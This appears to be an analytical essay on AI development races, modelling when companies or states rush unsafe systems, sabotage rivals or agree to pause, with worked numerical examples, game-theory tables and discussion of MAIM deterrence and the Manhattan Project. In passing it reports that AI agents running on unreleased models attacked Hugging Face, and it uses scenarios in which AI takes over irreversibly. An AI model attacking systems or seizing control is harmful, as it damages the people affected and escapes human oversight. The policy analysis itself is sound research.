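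Trout works for a company in the insurance business and proposes insurance as a remedy, so he has an interest in the solution. His account of the problem doesn't depend on that solution, since the limits of liability are standard economics. He adds that AI companies are in a race for market share that may decide which of them survive, and that young industries tend to attract overconfident founders. A founder who underestimates the chance of a disaster will spend too little on preventing it, even if the company could pay for all the damage.

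### Was any of these a last-resort gamble?

None of the documented cases was a last-resort gamble, because no company both expected defeat and knowingly accepted a high risk of disaster.

Google came closest to expecting defeat. In 2023 its managers feared for the search business that brought in most of its revenue, but the company was still highly profitable, and Bard was too weak to cause a disaster on the scale described in the race models. Meta was behind in 2025 but could try again. OpenAI was among the leaders when its executives told staff to hurry the tests in 2026. The executives seem to have underestimated the danger, which would be misplaced confidence rather than desperation in Sotala's classification.

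The cases are better evidence of everyday competitive pressure than of desperate gambles. Google's launch of Bard is the clearest example, and OpenAI's shortened tests in 2025 are probably another. Microsoft also appears to have launched its Bing chatbot to preempt Google, since Nadella wanted to move first. How a desperate company would behave is still unknown, because none of these companies was desperate and, until recently, no AI system was powerful enough to make such a gamble possible.

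That second reason is becoming less reassuring. More than two dozen sources told Mills about debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI, where many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be released safely. Researchers and employees fear executives will choose profits over safety. The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful*, a summary of the same reporting, says staff accuse managers of prioritizing victory in the technology race. The companies have not released those models, so this is still a fear about future decisions.

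Some people would keep the strongest models inside the companies permanently. That would reduce the risk of customers misusing them, but Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running on unreleased models.

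## What changes when the rivals are states?

After the attack on Hugging Face, California could take OpenAI to court, but no court can reliably enforce an agreement between two sovereign states, and no police force can stop one from attacking the other. A defeated state can also lose its independence, and its leaders can lose their lives, whereas the managers of a bankrupt company can look for other jobs. Instead of releasing its own system, a trailing state can sabotage or attack the leading state's project, which the law forbids companies to do.

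### How much a state could lose

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn that rapid advances in AI could upset the balance of power and make war between great powers more likely. They expect rivals to resist any state that tries to dominate the world through AI.

The political scientist James Fearon thinks such fears are exaggerated. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection from RAND and Perry World House (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that AGI will not enable a state to conquer a nuclear power. To do that safely, an attacker would have to destroy nearly all the other side's nuclear weapons at once or stop them in flight, and it could not rehearse either task realistically. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and keep its control systems off computer networks.

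If Fearon is right, enmity (e) between nuclear powers should be well below 1, because the loser would survive. States without nuclear weapons have less protection. A leader's own e may also be higher than the country's if a national humiliation could lead to a coup, as in Goemans's account of losing wars.

### The trailing state's options

A trailing state can accept defeat, negotiate, sabotage its rival or deploy an unready system. The table compares the expected losses, using the earlier scale on which defeat costs e and a disaster costs 1. The probabilities are invented for illustration:

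- An agreement would halve the loss from defeat, but the rival keeps it only half the time.
- Sabotage works half the time and then gives the state an even chance of avoiding defeat. It also has a 5 percent chance of starting a war as bad as an AI disaster.
- The unready system has a 20 percent risk of disaster and a 50 percent chance of failing harmlessly.

| Option | Expected loss at e = 0.3 | At e = 0.6 | At e = 0.9 |
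|---|---|---|---|
| Accept defeat | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Negotiate | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.68 |
| Sabotage the rival | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.69 |
| Deploy the unready system | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.65 |

Deployment is the worst option when enmity is low and the best when it is high. In between, the best choice depends on how likely negotiation and sabotage are to work. At e = 0.6, if the rival would keep an agreement only a quarter of the time, the loss from negotiating rises to 0.53 and sabotage becomes the best choice. If the rival then protects its data centres so well that sabotage works only one time in five, the loss from sabotage rises to 0.56 and deployment becomes the best choice. Protecting a project from attack can therefore push a trailing state towards premature release.

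Accepting defeat is more attractive if the loser can catch up later. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, suggests that China might be content to let the United States reach AGI first, expecting to make better use of the technology. China would then have more reason to steal American research than to destroy it. States have accepted large shifts in power before. The United States, for example, had the only atomic bombs until 1949 but did not attack the Soviet programme.

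Negotiation depends on whether each side can check what the other is doing. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in the same collection that AI is in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses look alike, and inspections thorough enough to tell them apart could expose military and industrial secrets.

Sabotage is most tempting when it is cheap and hard to trace. Mueller points out that a state has little reason not to try a cheap attack, even if it will probably fail. Retaliation in kind may not deter a trailing state, because that state may welcome an exchange that damages both AI industries. Even successful sabotage may only delay a rival. The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about a thousand Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them.

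Desperate states have also chosen open war. Mueller's example is Japan in 1941. The United States had cut off Japan's main supply of oil to make it end its expansion in Asia. The Japanese navy had reserves for about two years, so the embargo made waiting look like a slow defeat. Japan's leaders decided to attack while they still had fuel, although many of them doubted they could win a long war.

### Deterrence by sabotage

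Hendrycks and colleagues propose using states' temptation to sabotage each other's AI projects as a restraint. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Under it, states don't seek sole control of superintelligence because they know their rivals would disable the project.

The threatened responses form an escalation ladder, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* describes as rising from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, physical attacks and wider hostilities that threaten targets unrelated to AI. Starting at the lowest step gives the other side a chance to back down. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that the threat alone might make countries restrain their own projects, but that it is unclear how stable such a system would be.

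For MAIM to work, a state has to expect its rival's superintelligence to disempower it, be willing to attack, and face a rival that would rather back down than risk a world war. Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* divides the argument into similar steps. If each step has a 70 percent chance of holding, given the earlier ones, the whole argument has only a 34 percent chance. Delaney also distinguishes predicting that states will behave this way from recommending that they do. The prediction could be correct even if the recommendation is unwise.

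Critics mostly doubt that the threat would be clear and believable. Wildeford points out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that AI research has no obvious equivalent to the clear red line in nuclear deterrence. Unlike a nuclear attack, which is unmistakable, a training run that leads to superintelligence may look much like the one before it. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr finds the threat not credible and recommends mutual restraint and resilience instead. MIRI concludes that MAIM in its current form does not meet the conditions for stable deterrence.

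AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* identifies two possible intelligence failures. A state may miss a real advance, or it may mistake ordinary work for a threat and attack needlessly. The second error could be common even with good intelligence. Suppose 2 percent of the projects a state watches are dangerous, and its analysts flag 90 percent of those and 5 percent of the harmless ones. Only about 27 percent of the flagged projects would be dangerous, so a state that attacked every flagged project would usually hit a harmless one.

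In a September 2025 reply published by AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja argue that the tensions come from building superintelligence and are not confined to MAIM. This is a fair answer to the charge that MAIM creates the danger, since a frightened state might attack whether or not it had announced a policy. But the argument supports MAIM's prediction that states will be tempted to attack more than its recommendation that they use the threat of attack to keep the peace, because the temptation can exist even if the threat doesn't work.

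### Could the threat itself cause an early release?

A leader that expects sabotage has less reason to spend time on safety. Suppose it could deploy now with a 20 percent risk of disaster, or wait a year and reduce the risk to 5 percent. For simplicity, assume that it wins unless there is a disaster or an attack. Without a threat of sabotage, it should wait. Now suppose its rival has a 30 percent chance of wrecking the project during that year and winning the race. The expected loss from waiting becomes

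0.3e + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.3e + 0.035

If e is above 0.55, this exceeds the 0.2 loss from deploying immediately. A moderately hostile leader would therefore deploy early because of a threat meant to restrain it.

The result changes if the rival attacks only projects rushing ahead. If a leader that waits faces a 5 percent chance of sabotage, its expected loss at e = 0.6 is about 0.08, and waiting is clearly better. To encourage waiting, the threat has to come with a believable promise to leave a careful project alone. Intelligence failures weaken that promise, since the rival may attack a careful leader by mistake.

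Moving a project underground or improving its computer security would make waiting safer for the leader but would also change the trailing side's options. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if projects became highly resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on threats of missile attack and become dangerously unstable. Mueller notes the same conflict between protecting a project and leaving it vulnerable enough to reassure a rival. He is more hopeful about backup capacity and other measures that help a country recover from an attack, because most of them don't threaten anyone.

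### Root's model of mutual sabotage

In Root's model, the United States and China are two players who can cooperate or sabotage each other. In the single-round version, mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but mutual sabotage is the equilibrium.

The following example shows how this can happen, using numbers that are not Root's. Without sabotage, each state's growth is 4. Sabotaging its rival lowers a state's own growth by 1 and the rival's by 3. Each state cares about both its own growth and its lead, so its payoff is its growth plus the difference between its growth and its rival's.

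| What the states do | A's growth | B's growth | A's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither sabotages | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Only A sabotages | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Only B sabotages | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| Both sabotage | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each state gains 1 by sabotaging, whatever the other does, so both sabotage and end up with 0 instead of 4. If they cared only about their own growth, each would lose 1 by sabotaging, whatever the other did, and neither would do it.

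In the RAND prisoner's dilemma report, repeating the game made restraint easier for countries that could immediately notice and punish a rival's acceleration. But Root lists repetition among the factors that make competition worse, along with the possibility of "wonder weapons" and preemptive strikes.

One possible reason is that a successful first attack may prevent retaliation. Suppose each round has a 90 percent chance of being followed by another, so the game lasts ten rounds on average. Mutual restraint is worth 40 to each state. If A sabotages first and B retaliates in every later round, A gets 5 in the first round and nothing afterwards. But if the first attack leaves B permanently unable to respond, A can get 5 in every round, or 50 on average, so repetition increases the reward for attacking first. A lead in AI could leave a rival unable to respond if it helped a state build better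 defences and cyberweapons.

Root finds that cumulative risks from misuse, misaligned systems or the spread of dangerous AI could create conditions for cooperation. In the example, if each round of sabotage adds a 5 percent chance of a disaster that ends the game, continual sabotage is worth about 34 even against a rival that can't respond, less than the 40 from restraint. The danger has to come from the sabotage, because a danger that was just as high when both states held back would give neither a reason to cooperate.

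### The atomic bomb, 1942–1945

The American atomic bomb project began largely out of fear of a rival. German chemists had discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938, and the following year Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build a bomb. Many of the physicists who later worked on the project had fled Nazi rule in Europe. They knew how capable their former colleagues were and had good reason to dread a German victory.

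In the summer of 1942, Robert Oppenheimer gathered a small group in Berkeley to study the design of an atomic bomb. Edward Teller feared that the heat of the explosion might set off a fusion reaction in the air's nitrogen and ignite the atmosphere. Hans Bethe soon found that some of Teller's assumptions were wrong, but Oppenheimer still took the question to Arthur Compton, who oversaw the physics research.

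According to an interview that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959, Compton thought it would be better to accept Nazi rule than to risk ending humanity. He said he would have stopped if the chance of that had been more than about three in a million. Bethe later disputed that figure and insisted that igniting the atmosphere was impossible.

If the limit was really Compton's, it implies that his enmity (e) was very low. If a German victory had otherwise been certain and half of all bombs would have failed harmlessly, his e under the last-resort condition would have been about 0.000006. If he had put the chance of a German victory at only 1 percent, his e would still have been 0.0006. Hendrycks and colleagues mention the ignition worry when discussing why a state might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI, but Compton's limit was tens of thousands of times lower than that.

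The project continued while physicists checked the danger, which they could do by calculation, without exploding anything. A Los Alamos report completed in 1946 concluded that the air would lose energy too quickly for the reaction to sustain itself, though it called for further work because the argument was complex and its experimental basis incomplete. AI developers can't yet make a comparable calculation for a new model. Physicists did misjudge a different reaction in 1954, when an American hydrogen bomb exploded with about two and a half times the expected force because its designers had overlooked how one form of lithium would behave.

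After 1942, the race with Germany to build an atomic bomb was mostly imaginary. That year the German army gave up its leading role in the uranium project, which continued on a small scale and never produced a working reactor. In late 1944, an Allied intelligence mission found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos soon afterwards because he had joined to stop Hitler from having the only bomb, but almost everyone else stayed.

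Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the United States tested the bomb on 16 July. By then its leaders wanted to end the war with Japan, and some also wanted an advantage over the Soviet Union. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, was eager to have the result in time for President Truman's meeting with Stalin at Potsdam, which began the next day. The army did not warn or evacuate people living nearby, and radioactive dust fell on some of them. The case shows that a project can continue after the fear that started it has passed, and that its leaders can put a deadline ahead of the safety of outsiders. It gives little support to the idea that states knowingly accept a high risk of ending humanity.

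### Mistaken beliefs about who is ahead

A state that wrongly thinks it is losing has the same incentive to gamble as one that is losing. If e = 0.6 and half of releases fail harmlessly, a state with a 20 percent chance of defeat should tolerate a 6 percent risk of disaster. If it mistakenly believes its chance of defeat is 90 percent, it will tolerate a 27 percent risk.

A false sense of security reduces the pressure to race. German physicists in British captivity at first refused to believe the news of Hiroshima because they had assumed they were ahead of the Americans. That assumption was one reason they had not pressed for a larger programme.

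*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six crisis exercises that tested how people would advise a US president. Participants learned that China had started a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months, and then that an American company claimed to have reached it already. Those who thought AGI would give the first state to reach it a major advantage recommended more aggressive action, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. Those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China. The participants had no real power and faced no real danger. But they all received the same reports, so they disagreed because they interpreted the reports differently.

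Researchers disagree about whether a faster race would make such mistakes more or less likely. Sarah Kreps thinks the long period before AGI is the most dangerous, when states can't tell what their rivals have and assume the worst. She argues that rapid, visible progress would reduce the danger. Miles Brundage expects speed to cause crises. The balance between rivals could change within weeks or months, and a state that thought its nuclear deterrent was about to become useless might strike on incomplete information.

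Kreps's argument holds only if governments can observe things like test results and the scale of training. A state that fears sabotage has a strong reason to hide both. A fast race also leaves less time to correct a mistake. The United States took several years to learn that it had been ahead of the Soviet Union in missiles, and it had that time because neither side was about to win outright.

### Does talk of a race create one?

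In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh argued that calling AI development a race is dangerous even if no race is under way. The label can make precautions seem like a luxury and a rival's intentions seem worse than they are. If other countries respond by speeding up, the label becomes accurate.

American leaders now openly describe AI as a contest to be won. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes Donald Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and notes that in 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI. The paper argues that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, so the United States could provoke the competition it fears.

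Such talk changes little in a strict prisoner's dilemma, but it can decide the outcome of a stag hunt. In the earlier example with a 15 percent risk of disaster, a state needed to be at least 63 percent sure that its rival would wait. Speeches that lowered its confidence from 70 to 60 percent would make it race.

The usual reply is that the rivalry is real and politicians are only describing it. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh acknowledged that China had announced plans to lead the world in AI. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China, partly to slow its military use of AI. Chinese leaders would notice those restrictions even if every American speech were friendly. Mueller expects governments to trust a rival's actions over its words when the two conflict.

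But countries can compete over chips, exports and military power without believing that the first to build AGI will win everything. That belief is what makes a last-resort gamble seem reasonable. Mueller advises a leading state not to exaggerate the military power AGI would bring, but he doubts that the US government could do much to calm expectations, because AI companies have a louder voice and need to attract investors.

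## Can rivals slow down together without being forced?

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange in *Racing to Ruin*, which models when competitors stop voluntarily.

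Their second model, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (September 2026), shows that two profit-seeking firms can keep each other to a safe pace without a regulator if the danger is high enough and each firm can see what the other is doing. In Gan's model of November 2026, however, any voluntary limit on speed collapses. The results differ mainly because Gan's companies cannot respond to each other once the race has begun.

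### Racing and pacing

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* models two firms that each choose a development speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (full speed) and can change it at any moment. A firm's capability is the total of its past speeds, so one unit is a year of full-speed development. A safety level, which represents the state of safety research and the preparedness of institutions, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. Disaster is impossible while neither firm's capability exceeds the safety level. When the more advanced firm's capability exceeds it, both firms face a risk of disaster that may grow with the gap. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

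Each firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β. Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies. A firm that follows the racing strategy always develops at full speed. The pacing strategy depends on the firm's position:

- A firm that is behind races until it catches up.
- A firm that is ahead may race to a chosen distance above the safety level. It then pauses until either safety or its rival catches up. If it is exactly at the safety level, it can advance at speed g and stay there.
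- Firms that are level with each other race while they are below the safety level and then advance along it together. If they are somewhat above it, they pause until safety catches up. If they are far above it, they race on.

### When each strategy is stable

The conditions are simplest if the risk above the safety level is constant, at a rate λ. When both firms race, their profits grow at the rate α − β. When both advance at the speed of safety, profits grow at g(α − β), without any danger. Both firms are therefore better off pacing if the risk is greater than the growth they give up:

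λ > (1 − g)(α − β)

A leader whose rival will race whatever happens faces a different comparison. Its rival's progress costs it the same either way, so slowing to the speed of safety costs it the full return on its own progress. In exchange, it avoids the danger until its rival catches up. Slowing down is worthwhile if

λ > (1 − g)α

If the risk is below the lower threshold, only racing is an equilibrium. Between the thresholds, both racing and pacing are equilibria. Above the upper threshold, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not. When the risk rises with distance, the model replaces λ with an "effective hazard", the constant risk that would make racing from the safety level as valuable as it is under the rising risk.

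Suppose a firm's own full-speed progress raises its profits at a rate of 30 percent a year, its rival's full-speed progress lowers them at a rate of 25 percent a year, and safety advances at half of full speed. The thresholds are then 2.5 and 15 percent a year. The table shows the model's solutions for four levels of constant risk when firms discount future profits at 10 percent a year.

| Yearly risk above the safety level | Stable strategies | Longest wait for safety that level rivals accept | Largest lead that a leader at the safety level gives up |
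|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Racing | None | None |
| 5% | Racing and pacing | 4.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 10% | Racing and pacing | 8.0 years | 4.0 years |
| 20% | Pacing | 9.0 years | Any |

In the middle range, both firms would prefer to pace, but neither can bring that about alone. In an example from *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a leader slows down until its rival catches up, but the rival then keeps racing. The leader ends up with about 1.5 percent less than if it had raced throughout, because it gave up its lead for a short period of safety. The two thresholds are (1 − g)β apart, so this coordination problem covers the widest range of risks when a firm's progress most reduces its rival's profits.

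When risk is high in this model, a leader that holds its system at the safety level protects both firms until its rival catches up. This conclusion is the opposite of Tan's, where developers gain no protection by waiting.

The "pacing" strategy is less safe than its name suggests, because it includes racing when safety is too far behind. At a yearly risk of 5 percent, firms race if they would have to wait more than 4.6 years for safety to catch up, and if they race forever, disaster is eventually certain. The same equilibrium can therefore lead to lasting safety or to disaster, depending on how early the firms begin to hold back.

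In part of the middle range, which includes the example with a 5 percent risk, Fudenberg and Koh also found an equilibrium in which firms take turns developing beyond the safety level. Both firms earn more than they would by pacing, but they accept some risk of disaster. The model counts only the firms' own profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms also cared about other people's losses.

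### Faster safety progress and patience

Faster safety progress favours pacing because firms that keep to the safety level give up less growth. If safety advanced at three quarters of full speed in the example, the thresholds would fall to 1.25 and 7.5 percent. But when the risk grows in proportion to the distance above the safety level, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety advances almost at full speed. Firms that race then pull ahead of safety only slowly, so the danger also builds slowly.

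Safety research helps firms cooperate if it raises the level of capability they can reach safely, but it may undermine cooperation if it only makes development beyond that level somewhat less dangerous. In the example, cutting the risk above the safety level from 5 to 2 percent a year would leave racing as the only stable strategy. This resembles the risk compensation that Stafford and colleagues found.

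Patient firms are more willing to pace because they give more weight to dangers that come late in a race. Suppose the risk starts at zero and rises by half a percentage point for each year of racing. For firms that discount the future at 10 percent a year, the effective hazard is 4.2 percent, and pacing can hold. At a discount rate of 30 percent, it is only 1.8 percent, and the firms race. A company under pressure to show quick returns may therefore be less willing to pace than one with the same technology and more patient investors. If the risk is constant, patience doesn't affect the thresholds.

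### Why hidden capabilities make pacing harder

AI companies often have stronger models internally than any they have released. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* represents this with a fixed lag between building a capability and deploying it. During the lag, the capability is invisible to the rival and brings neither profit nor danger.

A firm that secretly speeds up gains a lead of (1 − g) times the lag before its rival notices, where g is the speed at which safety advances as a fraction of full speed. If g is one half and the rival takes a year to notice, the lead equals six months of full-speed work. The rival can respond by racing, but it cannot go faster than full speed, so it never closes the gap.

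In the example, pacing can survive a lag of up to about six months if the yearly risk is 3 percent, and about two and a half years if it is 5 percent. The higher risk makes cheating less attractive because the cheater is also exposed to the danger it creates. Below 2.5 percent, pacing fails at any lag. At 15 percent or more, pacing can hold at any lag, but racing can also persist if the firms start even. A firm that slowed down alone would then fall behind without reducing the danger, because its rival would still be racing ahead of the safety level.

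Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators with access to internal research could shorten the lag. That might matter more than the model implies, because unreleased AI systems can also be dangerous, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

*Racing to Ruin* examines a stricter kind of restraint, in which each firm decides when to stop development permanently. Developing the technology creates the danger, rather than using it, so the danger ends when both firms stop. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by the point where a firm would not want to continue even if its rival had already stopped. If they find out too slowly, both can end up racing forever because neither gains by stopping alone, and disaster is then certain. If they find out quickly but not instantly, both eventually stop, but they go somewhat too far because each would rather stop second.

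Better monitoring doesn't always help in that model. Suppose each firm thinks its rival might be a fanatic who will never stop. At moderate levels of trust, faster detection can at first make an early stop impossible to sustain, because each firm loses little by waiting for proof that the other has stopped. Stopping first becomes worthwhile again only when detection is faster still. A partial improvement in transparency could therefore leave two suspicious companies racing for longer.

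### A follower that adds no danger

Both models by Fudenberg and Koh assume that the danger depends only on the more advanced system. In them, a trailing firm adds no danger until it overtakes the leader, so it can race to catch up without making anyone less safe. The models therefore can't represent a trailing firm that gambles as a last resort.

The assumption also makes restraint look more effective than it may be, because it means a leader can remove all the danger by slowing down. A real follower might have a less capable model with much worse safeguards. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* gives both firms the same safety level, so a follower that has done no testing is as safe at a given capability as a careful leader. In the paper, no firm goes out of business either. A firm that falls behind earns less, but it still loses its remaining profits if there is a disaster.

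### Three labs in Gan's model

In Gan's model, three labs each have their own AI system, and each system adds a separate danger. The race starts with an AI that can fully automate the programming behind machine learning and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses a fixed share of its computing power to use for making its models more capable. It uses another 5 percent for safety and the rest to serve customers.

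Slower development gives labs more time to learn about safety before they reach each level of capability, but it also exposes them to the danger at that level for longer. With Gan's values, a year of safety research reduces all later danger by 64 percent, so slowing down helps. If labs learned nothing from safety research, delay would only lengthen their exposure, and even a common rule would not slow them down.

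The main inputs come from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. It assumes three companies, a full-speed period of 18 months and a 75 percent chance that AI takes over irreversibly, and gives these numbers "for the sake of example". Gan also describes them as a scenario, not estimates.

Monthly risks add up to a cumulative hazard, H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e⁻ᴴ, so a probability of 75 percent corresponds to H = 1.39. Finishing a month earlier is worth 0.25 percent to a lab because it receives its payoff sooner, and another 2.5 percent because it is more likely to win the prize for commercial leadership. A lab that delays alone removes a third of the danger that a delay by all three would remove. It therefore delays another month on its own only if a month's delay by all three would reduce H by at least 3 × 0.0275,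 or about 0.083. A common rule slows all three labs and leaves their odds of winning unchanged, so a reduction of 0.0025 is enough.

| What the labs take into account | Reduction in H that justifies a month's delay | Computing power for capability research | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing: the prize and a third of the danger | 0.083 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
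| The prize and all the danger from their own research | 0.028 | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| No prize for speed and a third of the danger | 0.0075 | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule: all the danger and no gain from being first | 0.0025 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

How much of the risk reduction comes from removing the contest for the prize depends on whether it is removed before or after the labs bear all the danger from their own research. Removing it first cuts the risk from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the reduction under the common rule. Removing it second cuts the risk from 33 to 6 percent, which is 39 percent of that reduction. The 65 percent given earlier is the average of these two shares. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of the danger gives every benefit of speed, including the prize, three times as much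 weight. In the milder scenario, where the risk at full speed is 25 percent, the common rule reduces it to about 4 percent, and the contest accounts for 69 percent of the reduction if removed first and 20 percent if removed second.

The common rule in the table is close to a complete halt, because labs spend only 0.06 percent of their computing power on capability research. They can still reach the end in 69 months because computing power doubles every six months, and by then 0.06 percent of a lab's computing power is more than its entire stock at the start. A government might not tolerate such a long delay. If the rule could add no more than 12 months, the best version would have labs spend 7.7 percent of their computing power on capability research, and the risk would still be 47 percent.

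### What one lab achieves by slowing alone

If one lab adopts the common rule's research share by itself, its two rivals cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent. The risk of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, which is 27 percent of the reduction that a rule for all three would achieve. Most of the drop comes from the slower lab's own system, since the risk would have fallen to about 61 percent even if the rivals had not responded.

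When one lab slows down, its rivals don't always do the same. They become more likely to win the prize, and their response depends on how large it is compared with the value that each lab keeps regardless of who wins. If the prize is relatively large, the rivals now have more to lose in a catastrophe and become more careful. If it is relatively small, they speed up. With three labs, a small slowdown by one lab reduces the others' speed only if the prize is more than three times the value that each lab keeps. In Gan's scenario, the prize is exactly three times that value, so the rivals barely respond to a small slowdown and only slow down in response to a large one.

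The three labs would not keep a promise to follow the common rule either. At that slow pace, a lab that finished a month earlier would still gain 2.75 percent and lose less than 0.1 percent from the extra danger. For the same reason, Gan expects that the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that sets no limit on speed, will not slow the race. Even if a rule made every lab raise the share of its computing power used for safety to 25 percent, the labs would put all the rest into capability research, and the risk would fall only to 54 percent. It would fall to 4 percent if a common rule also limited their speed.

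Gan's results differ from those of *Cooperating against Catastrophe* partly because Gan's labs choose only once, so none can punish another for breaking a promise. In the other model, the threat of punishment can keep firms to a safe pace. Restraint may also be harder for Gan's three labs, which each add danger, than for the other model's two firms, where the danger comes only from the leader. Gan acknowledges that the results could change if labs could respond to each other's progress. In the figures for one lab's restraint, the rivals know about it when they choose their own research shares, but the slower lab cannot make its restraint depend on theirs.

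### What would happen if labs published everything

Gan also considers what would happen if every lab published its capability findings immediately. No lab could then get ahead of the others, so speed would no longer improve anyone's chance of winning the prize. Each lab's research would also advance all three systems, so a lab that sped up would reach its own payoff sooner only by increasing the danger from all of them. Each lab would therefore weigh the full danger against the benefit of finishing sooner, as it would be weighed in setting a common rule, and the labs would slow to the pace of that rule without anyone imposing a limit.

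Removing the contest alone would reduce the risk to 12 percent, while complete publication would reduce it to 6 percent. This result is surprising because people usually expect open research to speed up progress. It holds only if no lab can profit from a discovery before the others have it.

In practice, open publication falls short of this in three ways. Labs publish with a delay, which gives them a head start. By Gan's formula, a three-month head start raises a lab's odds against each rival by about 25 percent, and a one-year head start multiplies them by 2.5. Labs also keep some research private, so they still have a reason to rush that research. Finally, foreign competitors can read whatever the labs publish without publishing anything themselves.

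A lab that kept one important finding secret could use everyone else's work and still get ahead. Complete publication would therefore need enforcement, and Gan doesn't claim otherwise. The AI Futures Project proposes a narrower version, in which companies would have to spend a minimum share of their computing power on safety research and publish the results. A company that used this share to make its models more capable would do all the work and give its competitors the benefit.

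### Why an agreed pause gets harder to keep

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) applies the same model of AI development to agreements between two countries. In the model, the follower starts six months behind and gets 81 percent of its initial progress from the leader's discoveries. If the leader pauses alone, the follower has less and less to copy as the gap closes, so it needs 12 months to catch up. A leader can therefore pause for longer than its lead without being caught, but not indefinitely.

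If both countries pause, each has a reason to restart in secret, and each has to pay for monitoring to deter the other. They will pay for it voluntarily as long as it costs no more than they gain from cooperating. But both continue to accumulate chips during the pause, which makes a secret restart faster. After a 24-month pause, the country that is behind could catch up in less than six months instead of 12. The other country then has less time to respond and needs more expensive monitoring.

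In Gan's example, the agreement holds for 18.9 months. If both countries also commit to verified safety research, it holds for 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8 months. If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries can't sustain an agreement at all. Racing remains an equilibrium in every case, so even a sustainable agreement works only if each side expects the other to keep it. Like those for the three labs, these numbers are illustrative, but the problem they describe is serious for long pauses, such as the five-year pause in Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for the United States and China.

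## Which commitments would remove the incentive to release early?

A promise to go slowly isn't very believable if the lab making it would gain by breaking it, and this is why the labs in Gan's model can't keep one. The economist Thomas Schelling studied how people make such promises believable in his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*. He argued that people can gain by giving up some of their own options, because this changes what others expect of them. For example, an army that burns the bridge behind it can't retreat, so an enemy that sees the fire stops hoping that it will. If the enemy doesn't see the fire, the army has given up its retreat without changing what the enemy expects.

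Schelling also imagined a kidnapper who wants to free his victim but fears that the victim will go to the police. The victim gladly promises to keep quiet, but would have no reason to do so once free. Schelling's solution was for the victim to confess to a shameful act, or commit one in front of the kidnapper, who could then expose it if the victim broke the promise. This makes the victim safer because the kidnapper has a reason to believe the promise and let him go.

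A commitment works if the rival can observe it, if breaking it would hurt the party that made it more than it would help, and if it gives the rival a reason to choose differently. Courts often penalize those who break commitments. Schelling pointed out that a company benefits from the "right" to be sued, since nobody would lend money to a company that could ignore its contracts. States have no such court between them, and the winner of a decisive AI race might no longer fear any court.

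### Promises with and without conditions

An unconditional promise to wait binds its maker whatever the rival does. In the stag hunt described at the start, if side A is certain to wait, side B gets 0 by waiting and −2 by racing, so a believable promise from A is enough to make B wait too. In the prisoner's dilemma, B gets 0 by waiting and +1 by racing, so B races and A gets −2, its worst result.

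Under a conditional promise, A commits to wait if B waits and to race if B races. In the prisoner's dilemma, B then gets 0 by waiting and −1 by racing, so it waits. B can believe the threat because racing is A's best choice when B races. But once B is waiting, A could gain 1 by racing, so the penalty for breaking the promise must be greater than 1. A also has to learn what B is doing in time to respond.

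An unconditional stop can also make a rival stop if it is visible and hard to reverse. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model such a stop by assuming that a firm would have to rebuild its teams and infrastructure to restart. If another month of development would raise the remaining firm's future profits by 2 percent but carry a 3 percent risk of disaster, that firm stops too, so the first firm doesn't need to wait for its rival to stop. A firm that only paused, and kept its staff and chips ready, would give its rival much less assurance.

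### Dividing resources between speed and safety

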